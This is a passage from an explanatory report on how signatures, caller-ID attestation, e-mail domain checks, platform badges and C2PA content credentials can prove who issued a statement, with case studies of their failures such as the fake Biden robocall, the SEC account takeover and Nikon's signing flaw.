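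For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anyone who recovered a key this way could sign anything in its owner's name. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July, when the finding also went to NIST's public mailing list.

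Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the flaw didn't weaken any signature in use. Competitions like this one exist to expose such flaws, and human researchers had broken earlier candidates, one of them in an hour on a laptop. But a non-specialist with $100,000 found a flaw that two years of expert review had missed, which should worry anyone who relies on signatures.

The factoring records set in September 2026 are easier to misread. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored the 896-bit RSA-896. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and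 about 30 GPU-years of computing.

This was faster engineering, not a new way to factor numbers, and the difficulty rises steeply with the size of the number. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) extrapolates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, which would take about a trillion GPU-years at Weis's rate. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. Older 1,024-bit keys are in more danger. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging signatures for keys of that size, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

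Unpublished results may matter more. On 2 December, three US agencies (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Neither statement names the affected methods.

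Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that they are probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use for signatures because their keys are much shorter than RSA keys. The National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators to look for certain algorithms, including these curves but not RSA. Hurst is less confident, because the alternatives that the advisory accepts were already in the NSA's earlier guidance. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays the security writer Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source had called one of these curves, P-256, "broken". Cryptographers also use that word for attacks that are not yet practical. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes some comfort from RSA's continued acceptance, since it suggests that AI systems have made no progress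 on factoring.

Whichever reading is right, a speaker who signs with one of these curves should prepare to replace the key. NIST released its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024, including a signature method called ML-DSA, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, with 3,072-bit RSA or a larger elliptic curve as a stopgap. Governments and companies have been shortening their timetables for switching. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google has chosen 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027.

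ML-DSA also relies on lattices, and in November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The panel still expects the attack to improve, and advises continuing the move, making methods easy to replace, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics. If checking software required two signatures based on different mathematics, a forger would have to break both.

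However, adding a stronger signature doesn't improve security while patients' phones still accept the weak one alone. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when the checking software no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Speakers therefore have to retire old keys as well as issue new ones.

### Whose key is it?

If a pharmacist checks the warning against an impostor's public key, the impostor's signature will pass. Jaap-Henk Hoepman's *Is Authenticity an Effective Antidote to Misinformation?* calls the link between a key and its owner particularly important and difficult to guarantee in practice. There are four common ways to establish that link.

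Websites use certificate authorities, which check an applicant and then sign a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a name. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and accept certificates from any of them. For most websites, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, so patients still have to know which name is the agency's. As Hoepman notes, in October 2025 fbi.org did not belong to the FBI and guardian.com did not belong to the British newspaper. Patients also depend on every authority on the list, since one careless authority can certify an impostor.

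PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, lets users do without central authorities by checking each other's identities and signing each other's keys, an arrangement called a web of trust. If Ana has signed Ben's key and Ben has signed Carla's, someone who trusts both Ana's and Ben's checks can accept Carla's key without meeting her. This can work well among colleagues who meet regularly and are careful about whose keys they sign. Most patients have no chain of signatures leading to the head of a medicines agency, and few would want to judge how carefully each person in the chain had checked.

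Under trust on first use, software stores the first key it receives for a speaker and alerts the user if the key later changes. Administrators who log in to remote computers have long relied on this. A patient whose phone has stored the agency's key for three years has good reason to think that a new warning signed with that key comes from the same source as the old ones. The method gives little protection to someone who first looks up the agency during a scare, when impostors are most active. The software also shows the same alert when an agency replaces its key for a good reason, and people who see many harmless alerts learn to dismiss them.

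Public logs help people discover false certificates. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and major browsers reject website certificates that lack proof of submission. Each log combines the hashes of its entries so that its operator can't delete or alter one without contradicting copies that others have kept. The agency can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. A log can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if somebody checks it, but it makes an impersonation much harder to keep secret. Some messaging services keep similar logs of their users' keys.

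An agency can combine these methods. It might use a certified domain name, watch the logs, keep the same key for years and print the domain name on leaflets in pharmacies, where a forger on the internet can't change it.

### Staff, devices and "speaks for"

The head of an agency rarely signs anything personally. A press officer approves the text, and a laptop sends it to a server that computes the signature. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) provides a way to reason about such arrangements. Its principals, the parties that can make statements, include machines and keys as well as people, and it treats a key as "saying" whatever someone signs with it.

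One principal *speaks for* another if a checker may treat every statement by the first as a statement by the second. Suppose the server's key speaks for the press officer, and the press officer speaks for the agency. Then a notice signed with that key counts as the agency's notice. A checker needs evidence for each link, usually a signed certificate. The logic includes a rule for creating links. If the agency says that the press officer speaks for it, the checker should believe the agency.

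An agency that delegates authority to sign its statements is exposed to security weaknesses at every link in the chain of delegation. An intruder who controls the press officer's laptop can issue statements that checkers can't distinguish from the agency's own.

Lampson and colleagues provide two ways to limit the damage. A principal can act in a *role*, so the agency might let the press officer speak for it only "as recall announcer", with no other authority. Several people can also form a joint principal. If only the press officer and a senior pharmacist together speak for the agency, an intruder who controls one account can't issue an all-clear. Software can then enforce the need for the second approver from the earlier example. Because the head and the agency are separate principals, the agency can end the head's authority without withdrawing the tablet warning.

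Attribute-based signatures show that a signer has a certain attribute without identifying them. As Hoepman explains, an issuer such as a medical register gives each doctor a credential for signing "as a medical doctor". Readers have to trust the issuer to give credentials only to people who qualify, and the doctors not to share them.

### Stolen keys, forced signatures and dates

A thief with a copy of the private key can produce signatures that no calculation can distinguish from genuine ones. Organisations therefore often keep keys inside special hardware that signs messages but doesn't release the key. This stops an intruder from copying the key, but not from using the hardware to sign a false all-clear during the break-in. Hoepman adds that a signing device must sign exactly the text its user sees, and only when the user tells it to. Malicious software that displays one batch number but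 submits another for signing would get a false message signed without stealing the key.

After a theft, the owner can revoke the key by having the certificate authority announce that nobody should trust it. Software that checks signatures has to receive that announcement. If it can't reach the authority, it must either reject genuine messages or risk accepting forged ones, and browsers have often done the latter. Certificates that expire after a few weeks reduce the damage, because a stolen key soon becomes useless even on phones that never received the announcement.

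If a thief takes the key on Tuesday and the agency revokes it on Thursday, patients should still believe the warning the agency signed on Monday. But the thief can write Monday's date on a forgery. A time-stamping service solves this by signing the hash of a message together with the current time. The real warning has a stamp from Monday, and the thief can't get one without the service's help. Time stamps also protect old statements if someone later breaks the signature method, as long as the service's own method is still sound or someone renews the stamps before it fails.

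A time stamp shows only that a message existed by a certain time. Someone could add a new time stamp to a remark the head made three years ago about a different product. The head can guard against this by including the date and the product's name in the signed statement.

Checking a signature cannot reveal coercion, because an official who signs at gunpoint still produces a valid one. Requiring approval from two people in different buildings makes coercion harder. A compulsory delay does too, but it is dangerous if patients are taking contaminated tablets in the meantime. An official who regrets a signed statement can also falsely claim that someone stole the key. A prompt, time-stamped report of a theft is more believable than one made after the statement has caused trouble.

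### What the signer meant

Even if the agency's keys are secure and its staff are reliable, a valid signature doesn't show that the statement is true or that readers are seeing it in context. It also doesn't show that the agency's head wrote the text, or even read it before an assistant signed it.

Hoepman asks what signing a message means. The signer might believe the message, like it or have been paid to promote it, or might only have pressed a repost button in software that adds a signature automatically. He also observes that the more automatic signing becomes, the less a signature reveals about intent. This is a problem for designers, because busy people will sign regularly only if it takes almost no effort. An agency can reduce the ambiguity by publishing a rule, for example that it uses its recall key to sign only notices that two named officials have read in full.

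### Should everyone sign?

Bart Jacobs, a Dutch computer scientist, argued in *The authenticity crisis* (2024) that everyone should sign their messages online. In Hoepman's summary of the proposal, apps and browsers would check each signature and show the result in a protected part of the screen. Institutions would sign as legal entities, and individuals in their own names or as members of a profession. Readers could then see that a warning came from the national health authority and judge whether to believe it. A newspaper could protect a source by replacing the source's signature with its own, which would vouch for the content. An institution that signed everything could disown a fake by pointing to the missing signature.

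Jacobs accepts that signing a lie does not make it true, and that the scheme depends on people already having some trust in institutions. But he expects that knowing more about sources will help people judge what is true.

Hoepman doubts that signatures would do much against misinformation under either of two common explanations for why people believe it. If people are not paying attention, a clear mark could help, but only when they know the signer. Few people outside the Netherlands could judge a story signed by the Dutch newspaper NRC, for instance. If people believe what suits their politics, they will ignore the signature, or distrust the story more because an institution they dislike signed it. Reputable newspapers and scientists also sometimes spread misleading claims, and their signatures on those claims would be valid.

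He also raises practical objections. People often share news as excerpts and screenshots, which remove the signature or make it invalid. Most people have no signing key, and no worldwide system ties keys to everyone's identity. Social media already show an account name over a secure connection, so a signature might add little. And if readers learn to expect signatures, they may dismiss whistleblowers, people who need pseudonyms and small publishers who can't sign reliably.

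These objections are persuasive about misinformation in general, and Jacobs agrees that signatures won't solve all of it. They are less persuasive for the medicines agency, whose patients mostly trust it already and want to know whether it issued the warning. That question is about the source, so the fact that sources can be wrong is no objection. Unlike an account name, a signature would also reveal that someone had taken over the agency's channel, provided that the agency protects its key better than its social media password. Hoepman asks only for equal protection, which would leave the key as easy to steal as the password, and a thief might get both from one stolen laptop.

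The screenshot problem is harder to solve and also undermines Jacobs's point about disowning fakes. If genuine warnings circulate as unsigned screenshots, a missing signature doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake. The agency could instead keep a complete, signed archive of its notices at one well-known address, where anyone who sees a screenshot can look for the original.

Hoepman agrees that large, professionally run institutions could sign what they publish, and that the existing system of website certificates could support this. His predictions about readers rely on research into misinformation and account badges rather than a trial of universal signing, so the harm to unsigned speakers could be larger or smaller than he fears. But patients can check a signed tablet warning even if their neighbours sign nothing, so a system for everyone is hard to justify when a few thousand public bodies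 could start by signing their own notices. Pharmacists, newsrooms and social media companies could check those notices once on behalf of many readers, though patients would then have to trust these intermediaries as well as the agency.

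## Has signing worked for phone calls, e-mail and public accounts?

Some intermediaries already check identities on the public's behalf. Phone companies sign and check caller ID, mail services check which domain a message came from, and social networks put badges on accounts. The designers of these systems mostly wanted to stop spam and fraud, not cloned voices. But attackers have had years to adapt, so the systems' record is a good guide to how signing performs in practice.

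### What an A means on a phone call

Caller ID was easy to fake for decades because phone companies passed on whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. An impostor could make a pharmacist's phone display the medicines agency's number. Since June 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has required phone companies, with some exceptions, to sign caller ID under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN.

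The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains how carriers sign calls. When the agency phones a pharmacist, its carrier first grades the call. An A means the carrier put the call onto the network, can identify the customer and has verified that this customer may use the number. A B means the carrier knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number. A C usually means the carrier has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad. The carrier puts the number and the grade into a short digital record, signs it with a private key and sends it with the call. The pharmacist's carrier fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. It can then use the grade and other evidence to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

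An A is an attestation, a statement about the caller signed by a third party rather than by the agency itself. It covers the number but not the voice, so an impostor who rents a number and plays a clone of the agency head's voice can receive an accurate A. The system is meant to stop the impostor from using the agency's number.

Carriers need a certificate to sign calls, and the industry-funded Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) sets the rules for getting one. STI-GA (2026) counts more than 1,900 participating carriers, the smallest of which pay $450 a year.

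### Five years of signed calls

TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, publishes monthly figures on the calls its customers receive from other carriers. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature. That was the highest share the company had recorded, but it came five years after the FCC's deadline. Calls with an A made up 33.8% of the total, up from 25.2% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025).

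Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls in August and 1.6% of calls with an A. An A therefore roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, which is weak evidence. A pharmacist who thought a call had an even chance of being a robocall should still put the chance at one in three after learning that it had an A. A C is slightly more informative, since 7.8% of those calls were robocalls, which raises the odds about two and a half times. However, a robocall can come from a number the caller is entitled to use, so these figures may understate how well an A rules out a false number.

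TransNexus also looked at the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed. These carriers gave an A to 71% of their calls, which is close to the share for all signed calls. That share is 62% based on the company's total of 54.8% for signed calls, or 71% based on the sum of its separate figures for A, B and C, which is only 47.5%. TransNexus doesn't explain why the two totals differ. Either way, the proportion of As a carrier gives is a poor guide to how many robocalls it lets through.

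These figures all come from one vendor's customers, and signing rates vary a lot between carriers. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) summarises data from another vendor, Transaction Network Services. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers was signed, but only 17.5% of that between smaller ones. Signatures travel only over internet-based phone networks, so a call loses its signature when it crosses older equipment, which many small carriers still use. TransNexus suspects that some companies choose such routes to hide which calls they signed.

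The FCC also collected more direct evidence about false numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services found that some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers had given an A to 57% of theirs.

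### How the fake Biden call earned an A

The January 2024 calls that used a cloned Biden voice also showed a false caller number. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) counts 9,581 calls, fewer than the tens of thousands in other estimates, and traces how they reached voters. The political consultant behind them hired Voice Broadcasting, which used equipment belonging to Life Corp, a related company. Life Corp passed 3,978 of the calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put them onto the public network.

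The calls displayed the number of a New Hampshire political operative who was running a campaign to get people to vote for Biden and had nothing to do with the message. Lingo gave every call an A, relying on a one-page form from 2021 on which Life had ticked a box to certify that it had a verified association with the numbers it used. Lingo had earlier told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls with an A by accident.

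The FCC decided that a carrier can't pass its duty to verify numbers on to the customer. It proposed a $2 million fine, $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. RCR Wireless' *Settlement includes “historic” compliance plan, FCC says* (2024) reports that Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

The consultant needed only a carrier that would sign without checking, so nobody had to break the cryptography or steal a key. But investigators found the source quickly, and the industry's traceback group had identified Lingo within ten days of the calls. STI-GA argues that signatures make this kind of tracing faster because each one identifies the carrier that made it. If so, STIR/SHAKEN may be more useful for finding a careless carrier afterwards than for warning the person who answers the phone.

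### Why carriers sign false numbers, and what the FCC proposed

Checking a customer's right to use a number costs a carrier money and mostly benefits other companies' customers. One firm told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, not its integrity. The technical standard also lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number.

Even a conscientious carrier may not know enough to grade a call correctly. A business can get its numbers from one carrier and place its calls through another, which has no record of who owns the numbers. Or a caller may have bought service through a chain of resellers, so the carrier that signs the call has never dealt with the caller.

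The industry body has rarely punished false grades. Carriers need tokens to get certificates, and in 2025 the body's administrator revoked the tokens of 99 carriers that hadn't paid their fees and another 99 that hadn't supplied the revenue data used to calculate those fees. According to the FCC, the body has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason. It did revoke some after FCC enforcement, and it says that carriers accused of improper grading fixed the problem, in some cases after a temporary revocation.

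Dishonest carriers can also come back. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 non-compliant entries from the database where carriers describe how they fight robocalls. STI-GA found only 52 possible matches among its participants, and by the end of 2025 only seven of those faced revocation as a result. Some of the others had another entry under an affiliate's name, and some quickly refiled.

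In May 2026 the FCC proposed much stricter rules. Before accepting another carrier's calls, a company would have to collect and verify details such as that carrier's owners, bank and real place of business. It would then have to monitor the carrier's traffic and cut the carrier off if it was a likely source of illegal calls. The industry body would have to do similar checks before issuing tokens, investigate complaints about both carriers and certificate authorities, and report to the FCC every quarter. A carrier could give a call an A only if it had assigned the number itself or had another approved form of proof, such as a certificate from the carrier that did. Carriers would also have to refuse unsigned calls that reach them over internet-based networks.

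The FCC expects this to make it more expensive for bad carriers to look legitimate and more likely that they will be caught. These effects correspond to the production cost and the chance of a penalty in the honest-signal condition. The plan looks feasible because the database had fewer than 11,000 carriers, compared with 471 million retail phone connections. The problem also seems concentrated in a few carriers. One company that analyses illegal calls told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the calls it examined.

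Better rules may not be enough. The notice calls vague standards the "primary cause" of improper grades, but about a page later it calls dishonest carriers the "main driver". Clearer standards would help carriers that are confused about the rules, but dishonest carriers will ignore the standards until someone disconnects them. Much therefore depends on enforcement.

These measures were still proposals in July, when another FCC *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggested ways to keep bad carriers out of the database. The FCC has since acted on narrower points. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November the agency cut off eight companies that had ignored requests to trace calls. Internet phone companies will also need new certifications for direct access to US numbers, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new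 robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The FCC barred several Chinese firms from such access, according to Phillips's *Fed up with robocalls?* (2026).

Stronger identity checks also reduce privacy. Bode (2026) describes objections from 16 groups to a related FCC plan to have phone companies collect a name, physical address, government identification number and alternative phone number from new and renewing customers. The plan would hinder impostors, but also people with good reasons to keep a phone number private.

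When carriers apply it properly, STIR/SHAKEN stops an impostor from spoofing the agency's number. The easiest remaining attacks are to find a carrier that will sign any call, or to call from an ordinary number and rely on the cloned voice. Scammers also use SIM boxes, devices that place calls through many mobile accounts at once, to get an A-level attestation from inside a trusted carrier's network.

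### Tying e-mail to a domain

E-mail began with the same weakness as caller ID, because anyone could put the agency's address in the "From" line. Domain owners now have three ways to prevent this.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send mail for the domain. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs the body of each message and some of its headers, such as the sender and subject. The receiving server looks up the signing domain's public key in the internet's directory of domain names and uses it to check the signature. The signature can also help outsiders confirm later that a leaked message is authentic.

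DKIM alone doesn't stop a forger from writing the agency's address in the "From" line and signing the message with a key for another domain. The signature would be valid, and few readers would notice whose it was. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) addresses this by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match a domain that has passed the SPF or DKIM check. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which can be "none" (take no special action), "quarantine" (treat them as suspicious) or "reject" (refuse them).

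If the agency chooses "reject", mail services that follow its policy will refuse a fake recall notice that uses its exact address, so readers don't have to remember to ignore unsigned messages.

Governments can get their own offices to adopt these tools quickly. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a 2017 order that required US federal civilian agencies to set their DMARC policy to "reject" within a year. DMARC adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months, and eventually passed 99%. These figures don't measure how much fraud the order prevented.

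Adoption is lower across the internet as a whole. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 60.2% of the domains it scanned and on 79.3% of those set up to receive mail. SPF and DMARC were both more common among the million most popular domains. Owners can also use SPF to declare that a domain sends no mail, and the study found this declaration on more than 200,000 domains that couldn't receive mail. An agency could do the same for its spare domains. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three mechanisms since 2024, but they accept a DMARC policy of "none", which allows forged messages to be delivered.

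Incentives probably help explain why federal agencies adopted DMARC faster than phone companies adopted signing. An agency that sets up DMARC protects its own name, while a carrier that verifies a number mostly protects strangers. The agency also doesn't have to wait for anyone else to upgrade their equipment, although receiving services still have to check the messages.

But DMARC protects only the exact domain. An impostor can register a similar name for a few dollars, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it, and pass every check. Many mail apps show the sender's chosen display name more prominently than the address, so the message may appear to come from "National Medicines Agency". As with website certificates, the pharmacist still has to know which domain is the agency's.

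A hijacked mailbox is harder to spot, because the agency's own server signs the intruder's messages. In November 2021 someone exploited a badly configured FBI website to send thousands of false warnings about a cyberattack. The messages came from a real FBI address and server, so checking the domain could not expose them. DMARC makes it hard to forge an exact address, but a look-alike domain is still the easiest way to fool most readers. To fool readers who check the address carefully, an impostor needs a stolen login.

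### What a badge is worth

Social networks identify speakers more simply. The company decides that an account is genuine and displays a badge next to its name. Readers don't check a signature, so they depend entirely on the company's procedure and on its control of its website.

For years, Twitter gave blue ticks to prominent accounts after its staff checked who ran them. In November 2022, under its new owner, Elon Musk, it began selling the same tick for $8 a month without checking identity. Within days, someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The company had to apologise for the false message, and its shares fell by more than 4% the next day, although other drug companies' shares also fell, so the post may not have been the cause. Other buyers impersonated companies including Nintendo and Lockheed Martin. Twitter suspended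 sales after a few days and later brought them back with a review process and separate badges for businesses and governments.

The old tick had been hard for an impostor to get because it required convincing a member of staff. The new one cost everyone $8, far less than a widely believed hoax was worth. The tick therefore stopped identifying anyone, like education in Spence's example once everyone paid the same for it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly because it considered the paid tick deceptive.

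Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets an organisation use its web domain as its account name. The organisation proves that it controls the domain by adding a short record to the domain's directory entry or a file to its website. It can also give its staff names under the same domain, so a reader who knows a newspaper's web address can recognise its reporters without relying on Bluesky's judgement. Setting this up takes the real owner almost no effort. An impostor would have to take over the domain to use the same name, but can still register a similar one, as with e-mail.

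Bluesky added blue ticks in April 2025, perhaps because many readers don't examine domain names. It awards some itself and lets selected organisations, called trusted verifiers, award others. The first verifiers included *The New York Times*, which can vouch for its own journalists. Users can tap a tick to see who awarded it. The system leaves some of the checking to people who are more likely to know whose account it is, but Bluesky still chooses the verifiers.

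Awarding badges carefully makes it harder to pass off a new account as the agency's, so the easiest attack is often to take over an account that already has a badge.

### A genuine account with a false announcement

On 9 January 2024, investors were waiting to hear whether the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would allow funds that hold bitcoin directly. That afternoon the agency's X account, which had a government badge, announced that the SEC had approved them. Bitcoin's price rose by more than $1,000. About 15 minutes later, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said from a separate account that the announcement was unauthorised, and the price fell by more than $2,000.

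The attackers got into the account through its linked phone number, without breaking into X or the SEC's computers. A man from Alabama used a forged identity card to persuade staff at a phone shop to give him a SIM card for that number. His accomplices could then receive the account's security codes and reset the password. A second login check might have stopped them, but SEC staff had asked X to turn it off six months earlier because they were having trouble logging in, and nobody had turned it back on. A court later sentenced the man to 14 months in prison.

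The badge was correct throughout, since the account did belong to the SEC, and it probably made the false post more convincing. The SEC could correct the story quickly because the attackers hadn't also taken over its chair's account.

The SEC did approve the funds the next day. By then, investors had good reason to check its website for the official order before believing a post.

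## Can recordings carry proof of their origin to the audience?

Investors could look up the official order on the SEC's website, but a patient who receives the tablet warning in a group chat may never visit the agency's site. By the time the video reaches the patient, other people may have shortened, compressed and reposted it several times. Any proof of who issued it has to travel with the file or be recoverable from it.

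The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta, publishes an open standard for signed records of a piece of media's provenance, which is its recorded history, including what made it and how people changed it. The coalition calls these signed records Content Credentials.

### From the camera to the patient's phone

Suppose the agency films its head with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a list of statements, called assertions, about the recording. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds but requires only two. One describes what happened to the file, such as "created", and the other ties the record to the video. The camera may add its model, the time and the place.

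The camera then lists the assertions and their hashes in a short document called a claim, and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which the camera stores inside the video file.

The assertion that ties the manifest to the video contains a hash of the file. This hash can't cover the part of the file that holds the manifest, because inserting the manifest would change the hash, so the assertion also lists the parts to skip. Streamed video arrives in short pieces, and C2PA's specification provides separate hashes for them.

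Next, a press officer cuts the first few seconds and adds a caption with the batch number. Editing software that supports the standard checks the camera's manifest and records the result. It then creates a second manifest, which identifies the original video as the "parent", lists the edits and contains a hash of the new file. The software signs this manifest with a different key and stores it alongside the first. The agency's publishing system might add a third manifest.

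When the video reaches a patient, an app on their phone can check only the last manifest against the video, because the uncut footage is no longer in the file. For the earlier steps, the app relies on the editing software's record that the camera's manifest was valid. Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues point out in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) that the standard therefore assumes a trustworthy editor. The history can also have gaps. If the press officer crops the video in a program that doesn't support the standard and then exports it from one that does, whoever signs the export also vouches for the unrecorded crop.

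The app recalculates the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list C2PA maintains. A time stamp shows whether the certificate was valid at signing. If every check passes, the app can display an icon that opens the video's history.

### Naming the speaker and labelling AI

So far, the history lists a camera and some software but not the medicines agency. C2PA says its core standard doesn't identify people or organisations, partly to protect their privacy. A separate extension lets them attach a signed statement of who they are.

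That extension is the part the agency needs most, because an impostor can buy the same camera, film an actor and get a valid manifest. The agency could film its warning on an old camera and still prove that it issued the video by signing the finished file in its own name. Cameras that sign their footage are more useful for video from people the audience doesn't know, such as a witness to police violence.

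Many companies use Content Credentials for a different purpose, labeling content made with AI. A field in the manifest records whether an AI system created or changed the content. Patients can't use this field to check who issued the content. If the agency used AI to dub its warning into Polish, the result would be AI-made but still authentic. And a forger could splice two real recordings of the agency's head into a fake statement by hand, without using AI.

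The agency wants its signature to survive, but someone using AI to deceive people wants to remove the AI label. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that users can easily remove signed metadata before posting a file. To deter this, platforms would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which would be reasonable only if almost everyone attached metadata to ordinary recordings too.

### A genuine signature on a fake photograph

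Nikon (2025) introduced a signing service for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Just over a week later, the company confirmed a flaw that photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then got the camera to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

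Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. In the e-mail, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, Nikon warned that the credentials on users' pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost their proof, as did anyone who had exploited the flaw.

But in April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues reported in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that an Adobe tool still accepted the signature on the fake pug picture. Another tool rejected it, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. It recommends storing the certificate's status in the manifest at the time of signing, but that wouldn't have exposed the fake,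 since the certificate was still valid when the camera signed the picture.

Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced time stamps without checking tools detecting the change. They changed the recorded location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a checking tool displayed the false one. Under the specification, signers vouch only for metadata they include in their signed assertions, and this location was not included. This is a defense of the cryptography, but a viewer who sees a location next to a valid signature will probably assume that the signature covers it.

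Some signed files also stopped passing verification after their certificates expired. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A trusted time stamp, added before the certificate expires, is meant to prevent this. The researchers recommend against relying on the system yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They say that version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 in April addressed none of their concerns.

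Better engineering could fix most of these faults, but it can't easily stop someone from filming a screen. A forger can play a fake video of the agency's head on a good monitor and film it with a camera that has none of these faults. The manifest will correctly identify the camera as the source of the footage. In terms of the honest-signal condition, the cheapest attack on a camera's signature may cost little more than the camera. Some Sony cameras record depth information, which can help reveal that they filmed a flat screen.

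However, filming a screen doesn't produce the agency's own signature, so an impostor can't use a stranger's camera to fool patients who look for the agency's name.

### What survives compression

Social media companies usually compress videos after upload so that they load faster. The compressed video can look identical to the original, but its bytes are different, so its hash is too. Cropping and trimming also change the hash. The checking software can't determine from a mismatched hash whether a platform compressed the video or a forger changed the batch number.

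The manifest is often missing because screenshots and screen recordings create new files without it, and many upload systems discard it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes a manifest as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent".

C2PA provides a way to find the lost manifest. The agency can add an invisible watermark, made of slight changes to the picture or sound that software can read as an identifier. Or it can register a fingerprint, a summary calculated from the content that stays much the same after compression. Song-recognition apps use fingerprints to identify a tune in a noisy café. The patient's app looks up the identifier or fingerprint in an online store and retrieves the original manifest. C2PA calls credentials that software can recover this way "durable". *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes watermarks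 and manifests as most useful in combination, because a watermark holds little information but can survive long enough to lead back to a detailed record.

A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one that matches the file. Suppose a forger changes only the batch number in the video's caption. The watermark might survive and lead the patient's app to the agency's genuine manifest. If the app then put a tick on the altered video, it would help the forger. The specification forbids using a watermark or fingerprint as a substitute for the hash. It would be safer for the app to show the agency's original video so that the patient can compare the two.

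Forgers can also add false credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that someone can remove a manifest, alter the content and sign it again, or paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture. A careful viewer could notice that the new signature carries a different name. The pasted icon would fool only people who don't try to open it.

### Signatures designed for excerpts

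Researchers have tried to make signatures that still work after someone cuts or compresses a recording. *MERKLESPEECH* (Ono, 2026) signs speech in two-second chunks, so a listener can check a quotation without the whole interview.

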